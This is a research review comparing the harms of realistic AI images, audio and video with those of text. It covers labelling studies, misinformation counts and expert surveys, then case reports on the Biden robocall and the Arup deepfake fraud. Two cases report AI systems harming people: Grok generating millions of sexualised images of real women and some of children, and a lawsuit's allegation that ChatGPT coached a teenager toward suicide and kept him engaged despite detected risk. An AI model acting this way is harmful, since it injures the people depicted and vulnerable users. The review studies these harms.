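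There is some evidence that warnings also fall short for text. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people that AI makes mistakes did not, by itself, reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. Clark and Lewandowsky cite one in which warnings had no significant effect on how persuasive people found political messages tailored to them. So both text and realistic media can still influence people after a warning, but nobody has measured whether the remaining influence is larger for a video than for a paragraph with the same claim and warning.

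### Intimate images and the people they show

Labels seem to make much less difference for intimate images. *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults about several kinds of deepfake. Participants thought non-consensual pornographic deepfakes were extremely harmful, and labelling them as fictional did not make them seem less wrong. Other deepfakes seemed substantially less wrong when they were labelled as fictional or when they didn't depict the person in a defamatory way, such as taking illegal drugs.

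In a follow-up, people judged making and sharing a pornographic deepfake to be as harmful as sharing a genuine intimate image without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. This suggests that the public doesn't think the wrong lies mainly in deceiving viewers. If it did, the label should have made the deepfake seem less wrong, and people should have judged fake and genuine images differently. But these are bystanders' moral judgments, which don't measure how much victims suffer or whether they suffer less when everyone knows the image is fake.

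Victims' accounts are consistent with public opinion. According to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a review of research on sexual images of children, victims report humiliation, anxiety and loss of control over their image even when the material is entirely synthetic. Some were photographed being abused years ago, and their likenesses now appear in new AI images. According to the review, it is not yet clear whether synthetic images cause a distinct pattern of trauma.

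Surveys show that abuse involving intimate images is common, but they provide little evidence about realism. For *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), Umbach and colleagues surveyed adults in several countries in mid-2023. They asked whether anyone had taken, created or shared intimate images of the respondents without consent, or threatened to share them. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) reports that 22.6 per cent of the 16,000 respondents had experienced this, with higher rates among those under 35 (33 per cent) and LGBTQ+ respondents (38.5 per cent). These figures combine genuine and synthetic images.

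An earlier survey by Flynn and colleagues, described in *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), covered deepfakes and digitally altered images. About 14 per cent of respondents had experienced at least one form of abuse. About 11 per cent said that somebody had created such an image of them, 10 per cent that somebody had distributed one, and 10 per cent that somebody had threatened to. Men reported more victimisation than women overall. The survey came out in 2022, before AI image generators were widely available, and "digitally altered" covers crude edits as well as convincing ones, so some of the images probably couldn't have fooled anyone. However, the survey didn't compare the effects of convincing and unconvincing fakes.

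Current or former partners are the most common perpetrators of this kind of abuse. When somebody sends an image to the victim's friends or colleagues, a fairly rough likeness may be enough for them to recognise the victim.

To find out how much photorealism adds to the harm, researchers could prepare a photorealistic nude, a painting, a crude cartoon and a written sexual account of one consenting real person, all clearly labelled as invented, and ask that person and others how harmful each would be. None of the studies here made that comparison, and it appears to be missing from the literature. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed digitally generated nude images to 1,925 adults in the United States, the UK and Australia and asked about harm and blame, but they varied the race and gender of the person shown, not how realistic the image was.

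The closest evidence comes from Kugler and Pace, who compared deepfakes with writing only for content that isn't pornographic. Their participants thought a defamatory deepfake was more harmful than a defamatory written story. This suggests that people would also consider an intimate deepfake more harmful than a written sexual account. But a defamatory deepfake may seem worse because it is more believable, and that reason would not apply when everyone knows an image is fake.

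Benn (2025) makes a philosophical argument in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that making pornography from a person, their likeness or their photograph wrongs them if they have not consented. The argument does not depend on realism, so a recognisable drawing would presumably need consent too, because it uses a person's likeness. A deepfake that puts a celebrity's face on an unknown woman's body would presumably also need the woman's consent, because it uses her photograph, even if nobody can tell who she is. The argument less clearly covers a written account, which may use only a name.

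Benn's argument supports a ban on intimate images of real people in any visual style, but it doesn't imply that they are all equally harmful. Photorealism could make an image more harmful even when nobody is deceived, because the victim may find it more like seeing their own body exposed. If somebody crops the word "fake" off a photorealistic nude and sends it on, the next viewer may also mistake it for a photograph, which wouldn't happen with a cartoon.

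Sexual images can also damage a career. In *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians' Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects*, an experiment, 1,904 Americans saw explicit, private or control images of a fictitious politician in a mock social media feed. The explicit images lowered the politician's ratings for trustworthiness, competence and leadership, and made participants less willing to vote for the politician. Men lost more support than women, contrary to what the researchers expected. Some of the loss may come from participants who thought the images were real photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage the images would do if everyone knew they were fake.

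### Emotional reactions to pictures and words

An image can upset people who know that AI made it. To measure how much the medium contributes, researchers would have to show one group a disturbing picture, give another group a written description of the same scene, tell both groups that the scene was invented, and compare their distress. The experiments on AI-made content described here did not do this, so they do not measure the size of the medium's effect.

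The pictures in Ciccarone's recombined news clips changed viewers' emotions. But every clip also had narration, so the experiment can't show whether a picture upsets people more than a good description would.

*Deepfake smiles matter less* tested whether believing that a face is AI-made changes how people react to it. Smiles that participants believed were AI-made had less effect on their immediate emotional responses and seemed less distinct from a neutral expression. Angry faces had about as much effect when participants believed they were AI-made as when they believed they were real. Something similar to the result for smiles may be true of other pleasant images. *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women* cites research in which people generally preferred AI-made pictures of food to real photographs, but less so when they knew which pictures were AI-made.

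If this pattern holds more widely, labelling an image as AI-made would remove some of the appeal of a pleasant fake but leave most of the emotional impact of a threatening one. However, an angry face is a very mild stimulus compared with a massacre or a suicide, and the study had no text condition. Developers may be right to be stricter about gory pictures than gory prose, but these experiments don't show how much stricter to be.

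### Chatbots that speak and chatbots that write

A voice makes a chatbot more lifelike, usually without misleading anyone about what it is. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects people's wellbeing in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in an expressive voice. They measured outcomes including loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbots, about 11 per person per day.

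The choice of text or voice had no significant effect on these outcomes. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported differences between voice and text, which people may still quote. The revised version, from October 2025, does not report them.

The trial could have missed a small effect of voice, but probably not one as large as the 0.27 standard deviations by which genuine videos raised belief compared with their transcripts. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, each chatbot had about 327 users, and the margin of error on the difference between any two chatbots would be around 0.15 standard deviations. A trial of this size also can't detect rare disasters, such as the deaths that families have linked to chatbots.

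The amount of use was more clearly related to harm. People who chose to use their chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Fang and colleagues assigned the medium at random but not how long people used the chatbot, so this is only a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also talk to chatbots more.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano focused on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in a chatbot, as a possible explanation for its effects on people's social lives. Voice could matter if hearing a chatbot speak makes people see it as more human. The *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* followed 149 people for five weeks. It encouraged 89 of them to use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for social and emotional conversations, while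 the other 60 used AI and the internet as usual. This is a better way to study the effect of chatbot use than comparing people who choose different amounts, but it doesn't test whether voice is riskier than text.

So a developer worried about dependence has more reason to track how long people use a chatbot than whether they use text or voice. Voice might still lead to longer use outside a trial, for example because people can talk while they cook or lie in bed. If it did, a developer could set the same limit on session length for text and voice, and voice users would reach it more often.

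### Realism, identifiability and time

The table shows how each harm probably depends on the three properties. "Untested" means none of these studies varied the property while keeping the content the same.

| Harm when people know the output is synthetic | Photorealism | An identifiable person | More time or exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A politician's lower standing | untested | necessary | greater after a second viewing in the US |
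| Suspicion of guilt despite a warning | probably increases it, by weakening the warning | necessary | untested |
| Injury from an intimate image | plausible but untested | usually necessary | untested |
| Distress at an image | untested against matched text | not necessary | untested |
| Loneliness and dependence on a chatbot | no clear difference between voice and text | not relevant | worse among heavier users, cause unclear |

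The entries for identifiability rest more on reasoning than on experiments. A fake can't lower a politician's standing unless viewers know which politician it shows. Once a person is identifiable, a better likeness may add little harm or a lot, and for intimate images this uncertainty is the most important gap in the evidence. A developer who allows sexual drawings of real people but refuses photorealistic ones is relying on an untested assumption about what hurts the people shown.

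## Data on what circulates and surveys of expert opinion

Researchers have counted the false pictures, videos and posts that users and fact-checkers report, to find out how many fakes people come across online and how often deceivers use AI.

### Misleading pictures and videos on X

Community Notes are corrections that users of the social media platform X write on misleading posts. For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected 66,135 notes about images and 86,131 about videos, dating from January 2021 to January 2026. They used keywords and an AI model to sort the cases into genuine material in a false context, edited material and AI-made material. When they checked 600 cases by hand, they agreed with 87 to 95 per cent of the labels, depending on the category.

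In the table, a viral ratio of 1 means a category is as common among each month's most popular 1 per cent of posts as among all posts.

| Type of material | Share of images | Viral ratio, images | Share of videos | Viral ratio, videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine, in a false context | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| AI-made | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |

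Genuine material in a false context made up about 69 per cent of the cases, nearly five times the share of AI-made material. It takes no skill to repost a clip of one event and say it shows another.

It also affects how much harm a developer prevents by refusing a request. Someone who wants to invent a riot in a quiet town can probably find real footage of another riot, so refusing to make them an AI video prevents little harm. Old footage can't replace the bribe scene, because nobody filmed that politician taking an envelope. Realistic AI media therefore probably adds more risk when it shows a particular person than when it shows a generic scene of war or disaster, even when both look equally real.

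AI-made material became much more common over the five years these totals cover. Chrysidis and colleagues found 1,524 AI-made images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025. Community Notes about AI videos surged after the releases of the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. Wider use of Community Notes may explain some of the growth, but the amount of edited material stayed fairly stable, so AI-made material probably increased as well.

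The true growth may be even steeper, because people are most likely to miss the best fakes. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six automated detectors on the AI images, and all six caught a smaller share of the newer ones. One detector's success rate fell from 75 per cent for images from early 2023 to 39 per cent for those from late 2025.

AI-made posts were also more likely than others to go viral. Combining the ratios with the shares in the table suggests that about a quarter of viral misleading images and about a sixth of viral misleading videos were AI-made. Most of the viral material was still genuine photographs or footage in a false context.

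This dataset includes notes that X never published, which is one weakness. X displays a note only if raters who often disagree with each other find it helpful, and raters reached a verdict on a note for only about 30 per cent of the posts. For the rest, the only evidence that a post was misleading is a note saying so.

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, used a stricter sample of 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025, each with a note that raters had found helpful. According to the notes, 7.3 per cent of these posts contained AI-made content. After adjusting for topic, type of media and account, they found that AI-made posts got about 12 per cent more views and 16 per cent more reposts than other misleading posts.

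Their results also give some support to the idea that video spreads further than text. Posts with a video got 46 per cent more reposts than posts without media, and posts with an image got 30 per cent more. However, people may save their most striking stories for video, in which case the medium isn't the whole cause. Posts with an image also got fewer views than posts without media, despite getting more reposts.

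Some of the AI-made posts probably spread because they were fun. About 19 per cent were about entertainment, compared with 10 per cent of the other misleading posts. An AI model rated 77 per cent of the AI-made posts as hard to believe, compared with 61.5 per cent of the others. The researchers had told the model that every post was misleading, which may have affected its ratings.

### Counts by fact-checkers

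Professional fact-checkers provide evidence that doesn't depend on X's users. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) collects figures from fact-checking organisations across Europe. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) reports that 15 per cent of the fact-checks its members published in the EU and Norway in June 2026 (210 of 1,361) concerned AI-made or AI-altered content. The share for February was 17 per cent (211 of 1,253; EDMO, 2026), so it did not grow between those months.

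Genuine material in a false context was common here too. One of the five most widespread false stories in Europe that June used old images and videos as evidence of protests in Albania. Some of the footage showed sports fans in Poland and Spain.

The longer-term rise is clearer in the UK. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) studied 112 fact-checks by the charity Full Fact, from January 2025 to March 2026, of claims involving confirmed or suspected use of AI. These made up 24 per cent of everything Full Fact published in that period, up from 8 per cent a year earlier.

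Of the 112 cases, 46 were images and 66 were videos, but in 21 of the videos only the sound was suspected to be AI-generated. Most of these 21 clips played a fake voice over slides or muted real footage, and many imitated Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, announcing new charges or restrictions. Classifying them as videos obscures that the deception is in the voice. A developer with strict rules for photorealistic video and lenient ones for voices would have missed these clips.

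Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also judged that 46 of the 112 items could contribute to real harm, such as violence or financial loss. Twenty-two items had at least a million views, but more than half of those had little or no potential for harm. The most viewed, with over 11 million, was a picture of fictional characters at a protest in Turkey. A fake video of a Conservative MP defecting to another party got only about 2,000 views, yet the claim came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

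### Text and audio that nobody flags

Only two of the 112 cases featured text from a chatbot. This doesn't mean that AI-written falsehoods are rare, because fact-checkers favour claims that are prominent or spreading widely, and often drop investigations that prove inconclusive.

Text is also much harder to identify as AI-made. The most common evidence of AI in Full Fact's cases was a glitch, such as a soldier with three hands. Glitches like this appeared in 68 cases. False text doesn't have them, so when a fact-checker debunks it, the case will usually count as ordinary misinformation, even if AI wrote all of it.

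The figures from X have the same problem. Drolsbach and colleagues classed a post as AI-made when its note mentioned AI, and people who write notes can rarely tell whether a short post came from a chatbot. Only 12.6 per cent of the posts they classed as AI-made had no image or video attached, compared with 30.2 per cent of other misleading posts. Some of that 12.6 per cent linked to a fake picture or video. Chrysidis and colleagues left out text-only posts.

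A better way to compare media is to run detectors on all content, not only on what people have complained about. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this for posts about the US presidential election from July to September 2024. Their detectors classed 12.3 per cent of images as AI-made but only 1.4 per cent of texts.

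By the detectors' count, AI text was more common than AI images, even though it made up a much smaller percentage of its medium. The detectors flagged roughly 339,000 of 24.7 million texts and 275,000 of about 2.2 million images.

The estimate for text is sensitive to false positives, though. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 100 human-written texts, about 244,000 of the 339,000 would be mistakes. The same error rate for images would produce about 20,000 mistakes. The detector could also have missed a lot of AI text, so these figures don't establish which medium was more common in 2024.

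Other early estimates vary widely between platforms. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites research that found AI text in about 2.5 per cent of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024, and in roughly 40 per cent of news contributions on the publishing site Medium and the question site Quora. On Reddit, fewer than 0.5 per cent of image posts were AI-made through late 2023, but that estimate relied on users to identify AI images.

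AI text has since become much more common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. Most of this text may be harmless, since the study measured whether AI was used to produce it, not whether it was true. Still, the fact-checks suggest that AI plays almost no part in written misinformation, and the growing supply of AI text makes that less plausible.

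Counts probably understate audio too. Fact-checkers often can't tell a cloned voice from a skilled impersonator, and a fraudulent phone call leaves no public post to flag. Full Fact's cases also included no sexual deepfakes, so they can't be used to estimate how common those are in any medium.

### What experts fear most

Surveys can cover threats that are hard to count, but they measure opinion. From July 2025 to March 2026, Loth and colleagues asked experts to rate, from 1 to 7, how threatening AI-made text, images, audio and video are for spreading disinformation. An earlier paper, *The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), reported results from the first 21 experts.

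The table compares the ratings with two of the counts. The figures for X show what was attached to the AI-made misleading posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied.

| Medium | Rating by 54 experts | Rating by the first 21 | AI-made misleading posts on X | Full Fact's AI cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 6.19 | 6.4 | 33% | 66 |
| Audio | 5.91 | 5.9 | not counted separately | sound alone in 21 of the videos |
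| Images | 5.74 | 5.8 | 54% | 46 |
| Text | 5.57 | 6.1 | at most 13% | featured in 2 |

Text ranked second in the first wave and last in the full survey. The survey was already open during the first wave, so the 54 experts probably include the original 21. If they do, the other 33 rated text at about 5.2 on average. The ranking depends heavily on which experts reply, so it is a weak basis for policy.

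Loth and colleagues directly invited 454 people and received 54 responses, a rate of 11.9 per cent. People who already worried about AI disinformation may have been more likely to reply. About two fifths of respondents were AI researchers or developers, and none worked mainly in Africa or Latin America.

The margin of error on each overall rating is about a third of a point. The ranges for media ranked next to each other overlap heavily, and even those for video and text overlap slightly. Each expert rated all four media, so comparing each person's own ratings might reveal clearer differences, but Loth and colleagues did not test for them.

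The order of the formats changes by topic, which makes the topic ratings more useful. For health, text averaged 5.80, images and video both 5.13, and audio 5.02. For finance, audio was highest at 5.65. For politics, video reached 6.31. The ranges overlap as well, but the pattern makes sense, since health advice mostly reaches people in writing and a cloned voice can authorise a payment.

The experts also chose up to three urgent risks from a list, and 78 per cent picked election interference through deepfake video. Cyberattacks and non-consensual deepfake imagery came next, with 46 per cent each. The election option combines a topic with a medium, so some experts may have picked it because they worry about election interference in any medium. A heading in the paper says that voice-cloning fraud came first, but this contradicts the results.

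The experts ranked video first and images third, but images were more common than videos among the AI-made posts on X up to January 2025. In the longer dataset from Chrysidis and colleagues, AI-made images and videos were about equally common, and images were more over-represented among viral posts. The experts may think a single video does more damage than a single image, though we can't test that with these counts. They may also have been looking ahead, and Full Fact's more recent cases include more videos than images.

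Fact-checks and Community Notes cover almost no AI text, yet experts rated text only about 0.6 points below video. The experts are probably closer to the truth, because detectors find a lot of AI text when they examine everything.

Only 3.8 per cent of the AI-made misleading posts on X were about health, compared with 11.2 per cent of the other misleading posts. In *MMMMM*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026) studied misleading combinations of text and images on X in seven languages and found that AI-made content was especially common in posts about technology and science. Posts with misinformation about vaccination tended to use pictures from news outlets to seem credible. These findings are consistent with the experts' lower ratings for AI images in health, but they don't show that AI text is causing the harm instead.

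The survey covered only AI-made media, so the experts did not rate genuine old footage with a false caption, which is the largest category of misleading images and videos on X.

### The argument from volume

Some experts who fear text worry more about its volume than about any single message. According to *The Verification Crisis*, a deepfake video usually makes a false claim about one event, which journalists can debunk. AI text can fill comment sections and review pages with posts from invented people, making an unpopular opinion look popular. It can also address each reader individually. In the first wave, 62 per cent of the experts put large-scale text spambots among their three most urgent risks.

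A harm threshold for single requests is bad at catching this. Suppose a fake comment has an expected harm of 0.001 on the scale from the bribe example, where the limit was 2. Each comment is far below the limit, but 10,000 of them have a total expected harm of 10. Refusing to write ordinary comments would be a poor remedy, because nearly everyone who asks for one is harmless. It would be better for a developer to look for accounts that generate thousands of similar comments in different voices.

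It isn't clear how often people use AI text in this way. In the 2024 election data, about 171,000 users shared the texts that the detector flagged, an average of only two each over three months. That looks more like casual use or detector errors than mass production, although one operator could run many accounts, and AI tools have since become much better and cheaper.

In the written conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, AI seems to have persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims in each conversation, more than by tailoring messages to each person. The argument about personalisation therefore needs some care.

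Mass production is no longer limited to text. Fake announcements of new charges or limits on personal freedom appeared in 30 of Full Fact's 112 cases, and many used similar backgrounds and voiceovers, as if made from a template. Debunking one such video does little to stop the next. As voice and video get cheaper to make, developers will need to watch for bulk production in those media too, including clips that would each seem like a minor hoax on their own.

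## Documented cases of harm in each medium

Unlike circulation figures, which count reported fakes, case reports can show what happened to people who saw a fake or appeared in one, though only for the few incidents that become public. The five cases here cover images, audio, video and text. The useful comparison for each is a hypothetical version in which the same content reached people as plain text, as an obvious drawing or with a clear label saying it was synthetic. These comparisons are partly guesswork, though in two of the cases the facts nearly settle one of them.

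### Sexualised images of real people

Users of X can ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter somebody's photo, and Grok's account posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually.

Interest in Grok's image generation surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok made more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

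Estimates of how many were sexualised differ mainly because researchers counted different things. The Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether each image was sexual, and people then checked a selection. It concluded that at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and put the share at 65 per cent, or about three million in 11 days. Its definition covered anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk in his picture of himself, and it counted men and children as well as women.

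In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud studied another 20,000 images, made between 25 December and 1 January. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53 per cent of them, and 81 per cent of those people seemed to be women. Roughly 43 per cent of all the images therefore seemed to show women in minimal clothing, which is close to the Times figure. This makes "at least 1.8 million" the safest number to quote. But it isn't a count of victims, because one woman can appear in many images, and using a model to sort images by content doesn't show whether a woman is real or consented.

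The estimate for children is less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* also notes that the counts relied on AI-assisted analysis, which can misjudge age. Bouchaud reports a higher share than the CCDH, with 2 per cent of images showing people who looked 18 or younger, but that figure isn't limited to sexualised images. Even the low end of the CCDH's range would mean roughly 19,000 sexualised images of children in under two weeks.

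Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Genevieve Oh, a researcher cited in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour from Grok over one day in January. At that rate, Grok's account would pass 43,000 images in less than seven hours, although a bikini picture is much milder than a pornographic video.

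On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which significantly reduced the number of images. The following week, it said that nobody could ask the account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app still undressed real people, and Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* reported that a safety patch had not stopped users from making such images.

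The label is the easiest of the three comparisons because the images almost had one. Anyone who saw the exchange on X could see the request to a chatbot and the chatbot's reply, so few of them can have mistaken the result for a real photograph. The images still hurt women, one of whom wrote "I didn't give you my permission" about a sexualised image of herself. A formal label would have added little, except for people who found a saved copy elsewhere.

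Plain text would probably have done much less harm, mainly because fewer people would have asked for it. Chatbots could write sexual descriptions of named people long before this, with no known misuse on this scale. In the invented example at the start, 5 per cent of people who asked for a video misused it. Here, at least 41 per cent of the images were sexualised images of women, and even if only half of those showed real women who had not agreed, one image in five would be abusive. The medium seems to have mattered because more people wanted to misuse images than text, whether or not anyone believed the pictures.

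The tool had attractions besides realism. It was free until 8 January, took one sentence to use and showed the result to the victim and her followers. Musk had also just treated it as a joke. A less realistic tool with the same features might have attracted plenty of abuse too.

Drawings are the hardest to compare. A recognisable cartoon of a woman undressed, posted under her own photo, could also humiliate her, but no experiment has measured whether it would hurt less than a realistic image, or by how much. X's eventual rule, as worded, covers images of real people in revealing clothing in any style, so applying it doesn't require that measurement.

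### A cloned voice before an election

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a recorded call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The voice told them to save their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting then. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, which included Biden's catchphrase "malarkey", and a New Orleans magician made the recording for $150.

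The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), later fined Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he was responsible for 9,581 calls. Scanlan (2024) gave a range of 5,000 to 25,000 recipients in *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State*. The FCC's number is probably more accurate, since it comes from the company whose equipment placed the calls.

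Nobody knows whether the calls kept anyone at home. Scanlan said it was hard to tell, and pointed out that turnout was a record for a Democratic primary in the state with an incumbent seeking a second term. But if one in 50 of the people called had stayed at home because of them, the loss would have been about 190 votes, too few to notice in a statewide total.

Three voters who got the call later sued. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), all three realised that the caller wasn't Biden, and all three voted. They aren't a random sample, because voters who noticed the fraud are more likely to sue than voters who were fooled and forgot about it.

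The voice may have convinced at least one person. Kramer had made the calls display the number of a local Democrat who was leading a campaign for people to write in Biden's name on the ballot. Confused voters called that number, and when the Democrat returned one of their calls, the woman who answered said that President Biden had called her. She may have been speaking loosely, but she doesn't seem to have been reporting a hoax.

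The clearest harm was the effort needed to correct the message. The local Democrat spent that evening and all the next day on it, and the League of Women Voters diverted staff and money to telling people that voting in the primary would not prevent them from voting in November. Fast publicity probably limited the damage. State officials issued a joint warning before polling day, and the news media were already covering the story.

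The legal outcomes are mixed:

- The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, a company that transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.
- In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, as Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reported.
- In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of the three voters and banned him from making similar calls anywhere in the country.

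As of December 2025, Kramer was refusing to pay either the fine or the award (Insurance Journal, 2025). He had argued at his trial that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national party had not authorised it, and that he wanted to warn people about AI. The League of Women Voters won its civil case on all four claims, but Kramer never appeared in that case, so the judge took the League's factual allegations as true without a trial.

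The $6 million fine is a poor measure of the harm a cloned voice does. The FCC imposed it for the false caller ID, an offence that doesn't depend on what the caller says, so a human impersonator using the same false number could have faced the same fine. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so bad. It had to show that Kramer meant to defraud people, but not that he had succeeded.

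A text message would quite possibly have worked too. In the Elizabeth Warren experiment by Barari and colleagues, the fake scandal deceived people about as often in text as in audio. A text in Biden's name, sent from the number of a known local Democrat, would have had much of what made the call plausible. Scanlan also told the Senate that a live impersonator could have done the same thing, and that AI was only a tool.

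An older case supports him. In 2020, before voice cloning was in common use, two men sent 85,000 robocalls to Black Americans to try to scare them out of voting, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation vs. Wohl*. That is almost nine times as many calls as Kramer made. Voter suppression by telephone didn't depend on cloning, although cloning made it cheap and quick to impersonate a president. By the League's account, Kramer needed 36 hours to create and send the message.

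If the call had opened with a label saying the voice was an AI imitation of the president, almost nobody would have believed that the president wanted them to stay at home. A comic impression, the closest audio equivalent of a cartoon, would have failed for the same reason. The voice therefore had to be realistic enough to convince people over the telephone, which is a lower standard than convincing experts who can replay a recording.

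### A video call as an identity check

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup got a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK, proposing a secret transaction. The employee had doubts, but he joined a video conference in which he was the only real employee. *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024) reports that his suspicions faded once he saw what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues on the screen.

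He then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week, according to the South China Morning Post. They totaled about HK$200 million, or roughly US$25 million. The fraud came to light only when he followed up with someone more senior at Arup, who knew nothing about the meeting.

Police believe the fraudsters made the conference in advance from public video and audio of the executive and had no real interaction with the employee, according to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator in June 2024. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

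The employee therefore received the same request in two media, and he was suspicious of the written message but reassured by the video. This resembles an experiment on the medium, but it involved only one person, and the video also differed in showing a group and in coming second, after he had had time to get used to the idea. Baron Chan, a senior police officer quoted by Tech Monitor, said the employee paid because the people in the conference "looked like the real people". Tech Monitor also reports his view that the presence of several senior figures put subtle pressure on the employee.

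Text alone would probably not have fooled this employee that day, but it does fool others. Chen and Hu quote a Hong Kong computer security expert who says that online scams have historically relied mainly on emails and text messages. He says deepfakes succeed because the public has learned to distrust phishing emails but not yet video. If he is right, some of video's advantage in fraud comes from people's habits and will shrink as those habits change.

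An audio call might have been enough to deceive the Arup employee. Loth and colleagues, whose experts rated audio highest for finance, describe financial voice fraud as an attack on an identity check. The Arup case also fits that description, since the employee wanted to know whether he was dealing with his boss. A video labelled as AI-generated or a cartoon of the chief financial officer would not have convinced him.

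The fake showed some managers discussing a payment, with no violence, nudity or scandal, so a filter for harmful topics would not have flagged it. A strict rule on photorealism would have caught it, but would also have caught every training video and advertisement that shows people in an office. The fake was dangerous because it showed particular real people to somebody who would act on their instructions.

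Hong Kong police had recorded only three deepfake frauds by the end of May 2024, including the one above. In another, an employee of a multinational trading company lost nearly HK$4 million after joining a fake video meeting that lasted nearly half an hour. In the third, a gang used face-swapping software to apply to finance companies for loans in other people's names, involving HK$200,000. All three frauds used a fake to convince someone that they were dealing with a particular person.

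Over seven months, the police also learned of 21 deepfake clips online that impersonated officials or celebrities. One showed Hong Kong's chief executive promising huge returns on an investment. The police had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result of these clips. Platforms removed them at the police's request, so perhaps few people saw them, and victims may not have come forward. But the contrast would make sense if a realistic video does most damage when it resolves a doubt somebody already has, such as whether a caller is really their boss.

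The Arup investigation was still open in late 2025, and nothing new had been published about the attackers, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*. The account of how the fraudsters made the video is therefore only what police believe, and no court has tested it.

### A death after long conversations in text

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in spring 2025 after talking at length with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes it as the first suit of its kind against the company.

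The parents allege that ChatGPT became their son's "suicide coach" and systematically cut him off from the people who loved him when he told it about his mental health. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market.

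OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its answer to the court, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it called the death a tragedy and said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and other risk factors that began several years before he first used it.

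Neither account is a finding. They also conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot could recommend help 100 times and still do harm in other messages. How much 100 referrals matter depends on whether the conversation had 500 messages or 20,000. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to prove that the chatbot caused the death, but it would also make any encouragement more dangerous.

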